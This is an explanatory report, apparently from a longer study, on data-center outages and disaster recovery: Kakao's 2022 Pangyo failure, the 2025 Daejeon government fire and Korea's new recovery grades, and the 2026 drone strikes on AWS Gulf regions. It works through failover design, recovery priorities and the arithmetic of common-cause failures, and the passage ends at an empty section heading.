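The science ministry and two other agencies published their findings on December 6. Kakao presented its own account the next day at its developer conference. A committee had prepared it, chaired by Lee Hwak-young, who had been Kakao's chief technology officer in 2007 and now ran another company. Kakao chose the investigator, so the inquiry was not fully independent, but its findings were unflattering to Kakao and agreed with the ministry's on the main fault.

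That fault was in the control plane. *Kakao Prevents Outages with Full System Multiplexing* (Choi and Cha, 2022) reports that Kakao ran its active servers in Pangyo and kept standby servers in a different data center. The tool for authorizing the switch to the standby servers had no second copy. Staff could authorize the switch only through servers in Pangyo, according to Daum News' *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*. They therefore needed the failed data center to activate the standby servers.

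Kakao had duplicated some systems only within the Pangyo data center, as Lee (2022) reported from the conference. Those systems lost power together with their copies. Data Center Dynamics understood the standby itself to have been in Pangyo, which seems to be partly right.

Authentication, which most of Kakao's services relied on, also ran under the sole control of Pangyo, according to Daum News' *All stakeholders blamed for Kakao server shutdown*. Lee and Gal (2026), in *Strengthening Data Center Resilience via Technical, Operational, and Institutional Policy Incentives*, add that the automatic failover system was installed only there, so staff had to switch services by hand. Set against the six steps, Kakao's problems look like this:

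| Step | Kakao's problem after the power cut |
|---|---|
| Detect the loss | Some monitoring tools were unusable |
| Decide to switch | No company-wide team was in charge, and staff had lost their chat tools |
| Redirect traffic | The automatic failover system was in Pangyo |
| Start the standby | The activation tool and the store of container images were unusable, and there were too few spare servers |
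| Restore logins | Pangyo alone controlled authentication |
| Check the data | Copies existed elsewhere, but the volume of data slowed the work |

The problem with the decision was partly organizational. Kakao's companies all responded to the outage at once, but nobody had set up a team in advance to coordinate them. Their staff normally shared decisions over KakaoTalk and Kakao Work, an office messenger, and both were down. The day after the fire, Kakao announced an emergency committee led by its co-chief executive, Hong Eun-taek.

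The missing activation tool does not explain all 127 hours of the outage, and a second copy would have helped most in the first hours. Basic messaging came back after less than 11 hours, well before the building had full power. On October 16 a Kakao vice president, Yang Hyun-seo, said that 12,000 of 32,000 servers were working again. Kakao did not have enough spare servers elsewhere to replace all those at Pangyo, so full recovery had to wait for power to return. The outage lasted another 42 hours after full power was back, which the committee put down partly to a shortage of staff.

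The remedies vary just as much in cost. Kakao promised three copies of its management tools, a third main data center, and an outside cloud to further protect KakaoTalk messages, according to *Kakao to Triple Investment in Service Stabilization... Dedicated Team Directly Under CEO* (Choi, 2022). Ko Woo-chan, who helped lead the work, said such measures could cost hundreds of billions or even trillions of won a year to run. Most of that presumably pays for buildings, servers and network capacity. A second copy of the activation tool should cost far less, and without one, the standby servers Kakao had already paid for were of little use.

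### How much the comparison with Naver can prove

Naver's servers in Pangyo lost power too. Parts of its search, news, blog and discussion services failed, as did its live shopping service. Some shoppers could not see product reviews, some readers could not comment on the news, and the pronunciation feature of Naver's translation app, Papago, malfunctioned. Naver restored most major services and functions in between 20 minutes and 12 hours, using systems outside Pangyo. The government's investigators credited Naver's duplication between data centers, including one it owned in Chuncheon.

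Naver was a tenant of the same building and lost power in the same cut, but it had most of its main services back by early the next morning. Kakao therefore cannot argue that nobody could have recovered quickly from such a fire.

It is less certain how much of the gap comes from better design. Kakao had concentrated its core functions in Pangyo, whereas Naver had its own data center in Chuncheon, so Kakao probably lost a much larger share of what it needed. Naver might have done worse if the fire had been in Chuncheon. The ministry evidently did not take it for granted that Naver could cope with such a loss, because it told the company to hold drills that assume the complete destruction of its main data center.

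The two companies' products differ as well. A search engine mostly reads data, so two sites can each answer from their own copy even if one is slightly out of date. A messaging service constantly writes new data, and its sites need matching records of which messages have arrived, so it is harder to switch sites without losing or repeating messages. The housing agency falls between the two, since looking up a claim reads data and filing one writes it.

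The evidence against Kakao's design therefore comes mainly from what investigators found inside Kakao. Heo and Joo, who compared Pangyo with the Daejeon fire, also concluded that copied data does not guarantee recovery if the tools for monitoring, deployment and access control are at the damaged site. They caution that their study covers only two cases and relies on public materials. This is enough evidence to show that the fault can disable a standby, but not how common it is.

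### The site-loss exercise

The Pangyo data center passed all 57 inspections that the Korea Electrical Safety Corporation carried out after it was completed in 2016, according to Lee (2022), in *'Kakao Incident' Pangyo Data Center... Passed 57 Safety Inspections*. Those results may all have been correct, but the inspections left out the equipment that burned, the UPS with its lithium-ion batteries, because the rules assumed that every UPS used lead-acid ones. The government had reportedly noticed this gap in the first half of 2022.

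A failover test can have the same kind of gap. If Kakao had tested its standby in September 2022 by moving one service out of Pangyo, the switch would probably have worked, because the activation tool was running normally in Pangyo. Kakao would have recorded a successful test without fixing the tool's dependence on Pangyo.

In a site-loss exercise, staff treat the whole data center as gone. They have to restore the service elsewhere without using any server, login, management tool or chat service in that data center. The agency compares the time they took with its recovery time objective, and the data they recovered with its recovery point objective. At Kakao, such an exercise would probably have stalled when staff tried to open the activation tool.

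Kakao does not appear to have rehearsed this. Hwang reported Yang as saying that the company had prepared for some risks but that the fire was "an unforeseen scenario". SK C&C had a manual for fires but no detailed plan or realistic drills. The ministry asked both companies to start drills. It had no legal power to enforce the request, and the minister said only that he expected them to respond sincerely.

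Exercises on this scale are possible. By 2025, Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, had been testing its systems for five years by switching off an entire data center, according to *Honey, I Shrunk the Data Center!* (Lalak, 2025). Its engineers physically shut down and restart servers, test whether the remaining capacity can carry the critical paths, and map which systems depend on which. LG CNS, a Korean data center operator, cuts the real power supply to check that its core equipment keeps working, according to LG's *데이터센터, 행안부 '재해경감 우수기업 인증' 획득* (2025). That is a useful test of how the building handles a power failure, but it does not show whether a tenant's service would survive the loss of the building.

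Operators have good reason to hesitate, because an exercise can itself cause an outage. Old servers may not restart, and the standby may fail under the full load. In June 2022 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took 19 of its data centers offline with a change intended to increase its resilience (Cloudflare, 2022). These centers made up 4% of its network, but the outage affected half of its requests. The engineers needed 44 minutes to undo the change, partly because they kept overwriting one another's corrections. This was an ordinary network change, but an exercise requires similar changes.

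An agency can reduce the risk by working up to the full exercise in stages. It can start with a meeting to list where each tool runs, which might have exposed Kakao's fault. Next it can block the network connections to the first site at a quiet hour while leaving the power on, with one person in charge who can call off the test. Cutting the power comes last because it is the riskiest stage and the only one that shows whether the servers will start again. If the network test fails on a Sunday morning, some tenants cannot file claims until the agency reconnects the first site, whereas after a real fire the agency may have to wait days for power.

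## Which services must return first: the Daejeon fire and Korea's recovery grades

A battery fire stopped services in the South Korean government's Daejeon data center on September 26, 2025. Kakao had standby servers that its staff could not activate, but the government had no working standby for many of these services. Staff had to restore them in some order, and giving one system priority delayed others. Some systems that protect people's lives and safety were low in that order because the government had given them low grades for having few users. In 2026, it regraded about 15,000 systems by how much their loss would harm citizens.

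### A fire during a safety improvement

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), part of the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, runs the government's shared data centers. Its Daejeon center opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement. After NIRS set up its own cloud in 2012, it placed batteries in the server rooms, and it bought its first lithium batteries in 2014. The Pangyo fire of 2022 alerted managers to the danger, and in 2024 they began moving the batteries away from the servers. A former NIRS official gave this history to 국가인공지능전략위원회, the AI strategy committee. Two days after the Daejeon fire, the president had told the committee to redesign government computing.

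Workers were carrying out this move at about 8:15 p.m. when one battery sparked and caught fire. The batteries, which LG Energy Solution made in 2012 and 2013, were past their recommended life of ten years, though they had reportedly passed an inspection in June (The Asia Business Daily, *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*). The battery industry suspected that workers had failed to disconnect the power properly, an explanation that suited the industry. Police focused at first on the "aged battery" (The Asia Business Daily, *NIRS Fire Targets "Aged Battery" as Police Launch Dedicated Investigation Team*). They were also checking a statement by workers and NIRS officials that the sparks came about 40 minutes after the power was off (Batteries News). By October 23 they had booked five people for professional negligence (w.media, *South Korea DC fire*, 2025), so they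 were evidently also investigating how the work was done.

Accounts differ on where the first battery burned. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) puts it in the basement. The fire department and the committee both place it in Room 7-1, a fifth-floor server room that burned out completely. Police found the spot using camera footage of sparks and smoke. The batteries were being moved to the basement, which may explain the confusion.

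Thermal runaway spread through all 384 battery packs, and the room reached 160°C. The fire department sent 64 trucks but held back on water for fear of destroying national data, and used gas instead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *384 Battery Packs Destroyed in NIRS Fire... Government Work Networks 'Paralyzed' (Comprehensive)* (2025). Gas had already worked poorly on the batteries in Pangyo. Firefighters had the main blaze under control at about 6:30 a.m., but it reignited two hours later and was not out until 6 p.m., almost 22 hours after it started. If complete copies of the data had existed elsewhere, the commanders would have had less reason to hold back on water.

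### Ninety-five days

The fire directly damaged 96 systems, if that is what w.media's figure refers to. The others stopped when staff shut down the rest of the center between 2:50 and 6:20 a.m., presumably because the cooling had failed. Staff repaired the cooling first, on the morning of September 28. They then started the network and security equipment, and began restarting the systems that evening. On the fifth floor, they first had to clean soot and dust out of the machines. Room 8 had no power until October 11, and the storage units in Room 7 were not clean until October 17.

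The government first counted 647 stopped systems. It corrected the total to 709 on October 9, after staff had restored N-TOPS, the center's internal management system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. For almost two weeks, the people in charge of the recovery lacked an accurate list of what they had to restore because the list was in the same building as the failed systems, though a printout in another office would have been enough.

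The disaster headquarters published counts throughout, which give the following curve. "Grade 1" is the top grade under the old system.

| Date | Days since the fire | All systems back | Grade 1 systems back |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | 3 | 73 of 647 (11%) | 20 of 36 |
| October 13 | 17 | 284 of 709 (40%) | 31 of 40 |
| October 17 | 21 | 357 of 709 (50%) | 31 of 40 |
| October 29 | 33 | 584 of 709 (82%) | 38 of 40 |
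| October 31 | 35 | 631 of 709 (89%) | 40 of 40 |
| November 14 | 49 | 693 of 709 (98%) | 40 of 40 |
| December 30 | 95 | 709 of 709 (100%) | 40 of 40 |

A high grade clearly helped systems return sooner. By day 21, staff had restored 77.5% of Grade 1 systems and 40.9% of Grade 4 systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reported that more than half of the Grade 1 systems were back within three days. The last Grade 1 system took five weeks.

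The grading helped less than those two percentages suggest, though. In the four days after the October 13 count in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%*, staff restored 73 more systems, none of them Grade 1. On October 29 the recovery rate for Grade 2 was 82.4%, the same as for all systems (The Asia Business Daily's *Over 80% of All Government IT Systems Restored After Outage*). This was most likely because a system's location in the building mattered as much as its grade. Staff could restart a minor website on the third floor at once, while an important system on the fifth had to wait for cleaning, new servers or a move to Daegu.

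### What people lost, and what offices did instead

The fire came just before Chuseok, Korea's autumn holiday, when many people send parcels. The outage disrupted postal services, the Government24 portal, mobile identity cards and the state's online procurement system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Families also had trouble booking cremations because the booking system was down. Staff planned to start restoring it on October 21, almost four weeks after the fire (The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Information System Recovery Rate Surpasses Half... 52.6% Restored*).

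Government officials lost access to their email and to Onnara, the system in which they write and approve documents. Many used private messengers until the official tools returned. They also permanently lost roughly 850 terabytes of work files on G-Drive, a shared drive. A higher recovery priority would not have saved the files, because G-Drive had no backup. On October 31, NIRS director Lee Jae-yong said there had been "no significant data loss", The Asia Business Daily reported. Presumably he meant the systems his staff were restoring.

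Some offices coped well. The online card that foreign visitors fill in before arrival stopped accepting Korean addresses because it relied on an address service in Daejeon. Immigration officers checked and typed in the addresses themselves until September 29, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). People could no longer get immigration certificates through Government24, so the ministry sent them to its local offices and waived the fee. Korea's national data agency put up a partial website with phone numbers and recent releases, and used social media to direct people to it.

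These offices could work manually because they still had counters, trained officers and accessible records. Officials whose only copy of a file was on G-Drive had no manual fallback, and a family could not easily find an available crematorium by telephoning every one in the province during a holiday. Manual processing also worked for immigration because the outage lasted only three days, and it would have been harder to sustain for 95 days.

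### Why no second site took over

Staff had about six and a half hours between the first sparks and the start of the full shutdown, far more warning than Kakao got in Pangyo. That might have been enough time for an orderly switch to another site if one had been available.

The government had planned a backup site in Gongju, about 50 kilometers away. But the committee found that NIRS had no active-active pair of sites, so no service in Daejeon was also running in Gongju. A NIRS official told the committee that many systems had no disaster recovery system and too little real-time replication. Staff therefore had to restore backups by hand and wait for new machines. Agencies had built whatever standby systems they could afford, without a common standard.

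At least one agency with systems in Daejeon had requested a standby for its Grade 1 system in March 2024. NIRS replied in April that it could not build one until it had settled its policy on standbys for that grade, and it had not done so when the fire broke out seventeen months later. NIRS ran the machines and the ministries ran the programs on them, but nobody was responsible for the risk to the system as a whole.

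Part of the difficulty is technical. If two sites are to hold identical data at every moment, the first has to wait for the second to confirm each change. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a signal to Gongju and back needs at least:

2 × 50 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 0.5 milliseconds

A delay of half a millisecond per change is too short to notice, but a program that makes 200 changes one after another waits an extra tenth of a second. With a second site 300 kilometers away, it would wait more than half a second. Older programs often have many such steps. Designers of the first dual sites are therefore changing the programs and databases as well as buying servers, according to 한 (2026), in *재난에도 행정서비스 '무중단'…행안부, 공공 DR 구축 시동*. The delay also tempts planners to put the second site close to the first, where one disaster is more likely to hit both.

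Other Korean public bodies had built a standby. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's nuclear plants, built a recovery center after an earthquake in 2016 and a typhoon in 2022 showed that it could lose its main center. It aims to be running again within four hours, and it has tested this by cutting all power to its headquarters without notice. The national health insurer told the committee that its standby takes an average of an hour and a half to start. These bodies have far fewer systems to protect than NIRS, but they show that the rules and technology of the time allowed a public body to have a working standby.

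### The case for a few large centers

The government had sound reasons for putting 709 systems in one building, and the fire refutes only some of them.

One large center needs one set of generators, one security perimeter and one night crew, while ten small centers need ten of each. Skilled staff are the scarcest of these. NIRS employed about 300 officials and relied on about 1,000 contractors, and a former official said that government pay made it hard to recruit good engineers. If NIRS struggled to staff three or four centers well, hundreds of small agencies would hardly do better alone. According to the committee, 69.5% of the public facilities running Grade 1 or 2 systems had not separated the batteries from the servers as of June 2025. Spreading Daejeon's systems across such facilities would have exposed many of them to the same hazard.

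Spreading systems out doesn't reduce the average loss either, unless the new buildings are safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a building has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fire that destroys it:

One building with 700 systems: 0.001 × 700 = 0.7 systems lost a year on average

Seven buildings with 100 systems each: 7 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.7 systems lost a year on average

The seven buildings have seven times as many fires, each a seventh as large. If each building burns twice as often because it has fewer engineers and older batteries, the average loss doubles.

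Still, losing 700 systems at once does more harm than losing 100 on seven separate occasions. The same repair teams can restore 100 systems much faster, and people are more likely to find another way to get what they need while most of the government still works. In Daejeon, officials lost the document system and email at the same time. But splitting systems among several buildings loses this advantage if each service needs parts from more than one of them.

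The fire is strong evidence against concentrating systems without a second site that can run them. It is much weaker evidence against large centers as such, because two large centers that can each carry the other's critical services would give most of the savings without a 95-day recovery. The evidence is also partly specific to the Daejeon building, a rented former research institute of the telecom company KT. It had run out of space and power, and the committee considered it hard to protect against fires and earthquakes.

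More broadly, the committee blamed a closed system that the government builds and runs itself, and recommended using private companies' clouds for everything except classified data. The government has since adopted this direction, as 최 (2026), in *[ET시선] 공공 클라우드 전환, 보안·개방 해법 찾아야* describes. There is a good argument for it. NIRS had to buy servers, and the cabinet did not approve the 130.3 billion won for them until October 21, 25 days after the fire. A cloud customer can often rent replacements the same day. Parliament had also tightened the safety rules for private data centers after Pangyo, while public ones lagged behind.

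But the data centers in Strasbourg and Pangyo were private, and they also caught fire. The task force that prepared the recommendation included executives of Kakao, Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, several of which could win the work. Their advice may well be right, and few people in Korea know more about running large data centers. An agency should still ask a cloud company the same questions it would ask NIRS, starting with the address of the second site.

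### Few users, low grade

Under the old scheme, officials gave Grade 1 to systems they considered essential, based on their effect on users and the importance of the service. In practice, grades depended heavily on the number of users. According to *Public Information Systems Reclassified* (Lee, 2026), some systems with a large effect on people's lives had a low grade because relatively few people used them, and this delayed their recovery after the fire.

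The number of people who use a service is a poor measure of the danger an outage causes, though it is easy to get, hard to dispute and a fairly good measure of inconvenience. One of the old Grade 1 systems was National Secretary, which sends people reminders, such as when their passport is about to expire (The Asia Business Daily's *79.5% of National Information Systems Restored* (2025)). Millions of people can use a service like that, and nearly all of them can wait a month for the next message. Only a small number of specialists log in to a system that tracks donated organs, tissue and blood, but a patient who needs a transplant may not be able to wait a month.

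A low grade also meant looser supervision before anything went wrong. The interior ministry's standard procedures for public software required nine steps for systems in Grades 1 and 2, covering things such as testing and program changes. For Grades 3 and 4 there were six, and the ministry only recommended keeping records. A safety system graded too low was thus more likely to fail, and then had to wait longer for repair.

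The government had begun to change the rules before the fire. After its administrative network failed in November 2023, parliament amended the law on electronic government in January 2025, and the ministry drafted a decree to give grading and fault management a legal basis. Neither the amendment nor the decree came in time to change the order of recovery in Daejeon.

### The new grades

In April 2026 the interior ministry issued a new standard and began regrading every system. Each agency proposed grades for its own systems, and a review committee chaired by Koo Hyun-mo checked them in five subcommittees. The committee raised the grades of some systems tied to life and safety, and lowered others that agencies had graded too high. The criteria in the strategy committee's plan were who uses a service and how often, how far the harm spreads when it stops, how many other services are linked to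 it, and whether people have a substitute.

The final deadlines come from *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026), the counts from Lee, and the methods from the strategy committee's plan.

| Grade | Systems | Back within | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | 73 (0.5%) | 1 hour | A second live site runs all the time |
| A2, essential to the public | 157 (1.0%) | 3 to 12 hours | A standby with at least 20% of the equipment ready |
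| A3, important to administration | 671 (4.5%) | 1 to 5 days | Continuously copied data, with servers added after the disaster |
| A4, general | 14,132 (94.0%) | 3 weeks | A stored backup at another site |

The A1 systems include the police emergency line 112, wildfire monitoring, customs clearance, the resident register and Government24. Public safety is the largest group, with 22 of the 73. The plan listed a welfare portal as an example of A2, so a tenant's claim for housing support would probably fall there too, and she could file it again the same day or, at worst, the next morning.

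Cost explains why the top grade is so small. The plan set aside 212 billion won to give 13 systems a second live site, and 94 billion won to copy the data of 121 others:

212 billion ÷ 13 ≈ 16.3 billion won per system

94 billion ÷ 121 ≈ 0.8 billion won per system

At the first price, second live sites for all 15,033 systems would cost about 245 trillion won, against 1.2 trillion for the 73 in A1. The 13 are probably larger than most, so both totals are likely too high, but covering every system would still cost far more than covering A1 alone. In February the committee was working with estimates of 133 systems in A1 and 400 in A2, and the final numbers are roughly half of that or less. The stricter review makes the plan affordable, but any system that the reviewers wrongly downgraded will be restored later after the next fire.

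Standbys also cost more than the repairs did. The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won in emergency funds after the fire, whereas protecting those first 134 systems would cost 306 billion. Based on its repair bill alone, the government could decide to take the risk. The case for standbys depends on losses outside that bill, such as the files on G-Drive, delayed payments and contracts that companies could not bid for. A second site also needs money every year. Experts had warned during the regrading that recovery systems need stable funding, according to 최 (2026), in *공공 1.6만개 시스템 등급 개편 착수…전문가 “DR 안정적 재원 필수”*.

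Some of the deadlines look optimistic. At A3, the data will be safe, but somebody still has to find servers for them within five days. One member of the task force objected that government procurement rules would not let an agency buy new servers that quickly, and NIRS's 25-day wait for its equipment budget supports his objection. The new limit for A4 is 21 days, but the health insurer told the task force that it allows four weeks or more for a service that has only an off-site backup. Almost 60% of the old Grade 4 systems were still down 21 days after the Daejeon fire. An agency can find out whether it will meet its deadline only by holding an exercise, and agencies with a recovery system must now hold a realistic one at least once a year.

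### Where the work stood in late 2026

Between January and March 2026, the ministry surveyed all 1,459 facilities that run public systems. It found 56 that did not meet the new requirement to separate lithium batteries from other equipment, and told their operators in May to fix this. Where the building makes separation impractical, the ministry offers help moving to a commercial cloud. NIRS finished separating the batteries in Daejeon in January, four months after the fire.

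Second sites will take longer. Work on the 13 priority systems, including the resident register, the ambulance service's mobile system and the organ and blood system, was due to start in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027. Data from the 121 other Daejeon systems graded A1 to A3 should be copied to Gongju in real time by mid-2027, but the servers to run those systems there are not due until 2028. The centers in Gwangju and Daegu are also copying data first, by 2027, and adding servers afterwards.

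Protecting the data first makes sense, since lost data may be gone forever while a stopped service will eventually return. But only 13 of the 97 A1 and A2 systems that the ministry counts in Daejeon are in the priority group. The other 84 have recovery deadlines of between one and twelve hours, yet until 2028 they may have nowhere to run if the building burns again. The strategy committee had hoped to build all 134 recovery systems in 2026, so the schedule has already slipped. The target date for all 15,000 or so systems is 2030. *공공시스템 재해복구 설계 확대…정부, 110억원 사업 추가 발주* (한, 2026) reported another 11 billion won of design contracts in July.

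The Daejeon center is due to close by 2030. The government was discussing a replacement with KT, Naver, NHN Cloud and others, and expected a detailed plan in early 2027. Fifty systems are to move to commercial clouds by the end of March 2027, and another 180 to 250 are planned for that year, according to 최 (2026), *공공시스템 민간 이전, 클라우드 큰장 열린다*. The first fifty are mostly agency websites and simple information services, because these are easiest to move. Moving them will free space in a full building but do little for the services people need most.

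### An A1 service that needs an A4 model

The grades apply to one system at a time, but a service usually needs several. Suppose a police emergency line, graded A1, starts using an AI model to turn callers' speech into text and find the address. The model runs on a platform that many agencies share. Most of them use it to summarize meetings, so the office that owns it asks for grade A4. Reviewers who consider the model alone agree, because they see it as a convenience for staff.

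Then the data center burns. The emergency line starts at its second site within the hour, as its grade requires. It sends the first call to the model and gets no answer, because the model's owner has three weeks to restore it from a backup. If dispatchers can no longer find addresses quickly enough without the model, the line is down for as long as the slowest part it needs:

longest of (1 hour, 3 weeks) = 3 weeks

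Everybody has met their deadline, and the emergency line has missed its own by 503 hours.

Each part should get the same recovery grade as the most critical service that cannot work without it. This rule has to apply at every level of dependency, because the model itself depends on other parts, such as a service that checks which programs may use it.

| Part | Grade on its own | What cannot work without it | Inherited grade |
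|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | A1 (1 hour) | – | A1 |
| Speech model | A4 (3 weeks) | Emergency line, meeting summaries | A1 |
| Access service for the model | A3 (5 days) | Speech model | A1 |
| Meeting summaries | A4 (3 weeks) | Nothing critical | A4 |

A service's recovery grade passes to the parts it needs, but their grades don't pass back to the service. For example, the meeting tool remains A4 even though it uses an A1 model.

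Korea's criteria partly address this, because reviewers consider how many services are linked to a system and whether it has a substitute. But counting links doesn't show how important the linked services are. A model with a single link looks unimportant by that measure, even if the link is to the emergency line. This repeats, on a smaller scale, the old mistake of counting users. In a mild real example, the online arrival card for visitors failed because an address service in Daejeon did, and whoever graded that service may not have considered its effect on airports.

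Recovery teams need the same information to decide what to restore first. If they follow the grades alone, they restore the emergency line first and then discover that it cannot work until the access service returns. They should first restore the parts that others need, beginning with those the A1 services depend on. That requires a current map of which system calls which, kept outside the data center. The plan gave internal messengers as an example of A4, yet Kakao's staff had trouble coordinating when theirs went down. If the recovery team depends on a messenger, that messenger needs to return before nearly everything else.

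An agency could object that inheritance will push a large share of government systems into A1. A shared platform with 30 models serves so many offices that some critical service is bound to need it, and a second live site for the whole platform would be very expensive. The agency can limit the cost by giving the emergency line its own small copy of the one model it uses, with enough accelerators for emergency calls, and leaving the rest of the platform at A4. It also saves money that a trained model rarely changes, so its copy doesn't need the second-by-second updates that a copy of a claims database does.

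The other way is to remove the dependence. If the dispatchers on duty can take addresses by ear at the busiest hour of the week, the line works without the model, and the model can keep its A4 grade. The agency then has to pay for enough trained dispatchers instead of a second set of accelerators. It should put that choice in writing, because if it later cuts the extra dispatchers, the model needs an A1 grade from that day.

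This choice may soon arise for Government24, an A1 portal whose AI version relies on the shared platform in Daegu. The platform can have a lower grade as long as citizens can return to the ordinary portal within the hour. If the AI version replaces the ordinary portal, the platform will need an A1 grade and a second live site.

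## Whether sites fail independently: the Gulf drone strikes and software faults

A second live site helps only if it survives whatever stops the first. On March 1 and 2, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, in two Gulf countries. AWS had designed its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to keep working after the loss of any one of its three zones, but the region lost two within a day. Eight months later, a software bug stopped Microsoft's email, meetings and AI assistant in 74 countries without any physical damage.

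### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The fire that destroyed Bati Courtage's server and its backups was a common-cause failure. A heatwave that overheats both of a hospital's data centers is another.

Suppose each of two sites is unavailable 1% of the time. If nothing links their failures, both are down together for:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time

That is 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that 5% of each site's failures come from causes that hit both. The sites are down together whenever a shared cause strikes, and also whenever two separate failures happen to overlap:

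0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06% of the time

If two sites are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If 5% of each site's downtime instead comes from causes that take down both, the overlap rises to about five hours a year, six times as much, and the shared causes account for 85% of it. Reliability engineers call the 5% the beta factor.

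| Arrangement | All sites down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites, no shared causes | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two sites, 5% of failures shared | 0.059% | 5.2 hours |
| Three sites, 5% of failures shared by all | 0.050% | 4.4 hours |
| Two sites, 1% of failures shared | 0.020% | 1.7 hours |

Adding a third site prevents less than an hour of downtime a year, because the shared causes disable the third site too. Cutting the shared causes from 5% of failures to 1% prevents more than three hours a year with only two sites. An agency can't measure this percentage for its own sites, because events that disable both are too rare. But it can list what the sites share, such as a river, a power grid, a software version or an enemy, and remove what it can.

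### Seventeen hours in the UAE

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on Saturday, February 28, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, a fire started at an AWS data center in the UAE. AWS blamed "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire" in status posts reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The fire department cut the power to the building and its generators. Firefighters had also needed the power cut in Strasbourg and Pangyo.

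For the rest of Sunday, the region worked as AWS had designed it to. AWS's main storage service, S3, can withstand the total loss of one zone, and it ran normally on the other two. AWS wrote that the event had not affected customers who ran their programs redundantly across the zones. New servers took longer to obtain because so many customers were moving to the two working zones.

At about 10 a.m. on Monday, a second zone lost power. Attempts to store or retrieve files in S3 now often failed, and so did many of the databases and other services that depend on it. Existing servers in the third zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones there or anywhere else in the region. They also had trouble with the web console and command line they use to manage their systems.

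Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes the strikes as simultaneous. The status posts put about 17 hours between the two power losses, which was long enough to copy a good deal of data abroad. Over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits per second:

17 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 76,500 gigabytes

That is about 77 terabytes, probably enough for a claims database but less than a tenth of what Korean officials lost on G-Drive. Customers had little reason to hurry, though, because on Sunday AWS called the trouble a localized power issue and suggested using another zone or region. AWS did not attribute the damage to drones until Monday afternoon Pacific time (early Tuesday in the Gulf), according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

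### A second country, the same enemy

On Monday morning, AWS was also dealing with a power failure in one zone of its Bahrain region, roughly 400 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. A nearby drone strike had damaged the facility, according to the posts reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A company with its main site in the UAE and its standby in Bahrain would have followed the usual advice to use separate regions, but drones damaged both regions in less than 18 hours.

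Distance did not protect the two sites, because both were within range of the same attacker, who had a motive to hit both. It would have helped against a flood or a grid failure. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. If that was the motive, Amazon's ownership of both sites was also a shared cause of failure. A copy with a less prominent company in the same city might have been safer than one with Amazon in the next country, although nobody could have relied on that.

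The designers of the zones had some excuse, because such an attack had little precedent. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. AWS had promised only that its storage would survive the loss of one zone, and it did. Customers who took that as protection against any disaster in the country assumed more than AWS had promised.

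### What AWS could not restore

On March 2, AWS expected repairs to take "at least a day", but they were still unfinished in September. Later in March, the conflict disrupted the Bahrain region again, and Amazon repeated its request that customers move elsewhere. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On April 30, Amazon said restoring operations in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. MongoDB, a database company with customers in both regions, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

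On September 15, AWS said it could not restore access to data held only in the first UAE zone, or to anything held only in Bahrain. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, adds AWS's explanation that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its redundancy was built to withstand. What a customer kept depended on where the copies were:

| Where the data was | Sunday evening, March 1 | Tuesday, March 3 | September 15 |
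|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the first UAE zone to fail | Unavailable | Unavailable | AWS cannot restore access |
| Only in the second UAE zone to fail | Available | Unavailable | Recovery still under way |
| In S3, spread over the UAE zones | Available | Older files often unreadable | Recovery still under way |
| Only in Bahrain | Available | Unavailable in one zone | AWS cannot restore access |
| In the UAE, with a copy in Europe | Available | Available in Europe | Available in Europe |

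In March, AWS said the third UAE zone was operating normally, but by September it had listed the zone as affected. AWS promised more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027.

Many customers fared much better than the table might suggest. StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability* records AWS's statement that "most customers have been able to re-establish their operations in other Regions", either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. This is AWS's own judgment, and it gives no figure. It also counts customers rather than data, so a small website counts as much as a ministry, and a company operating again in Frankfurt counts as recovered even if it lost years of records. But the statement supports the case for copies abroad, because customers could restore a backup in another region only if the drones had not reached it.

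### Banks, taxis and government offices

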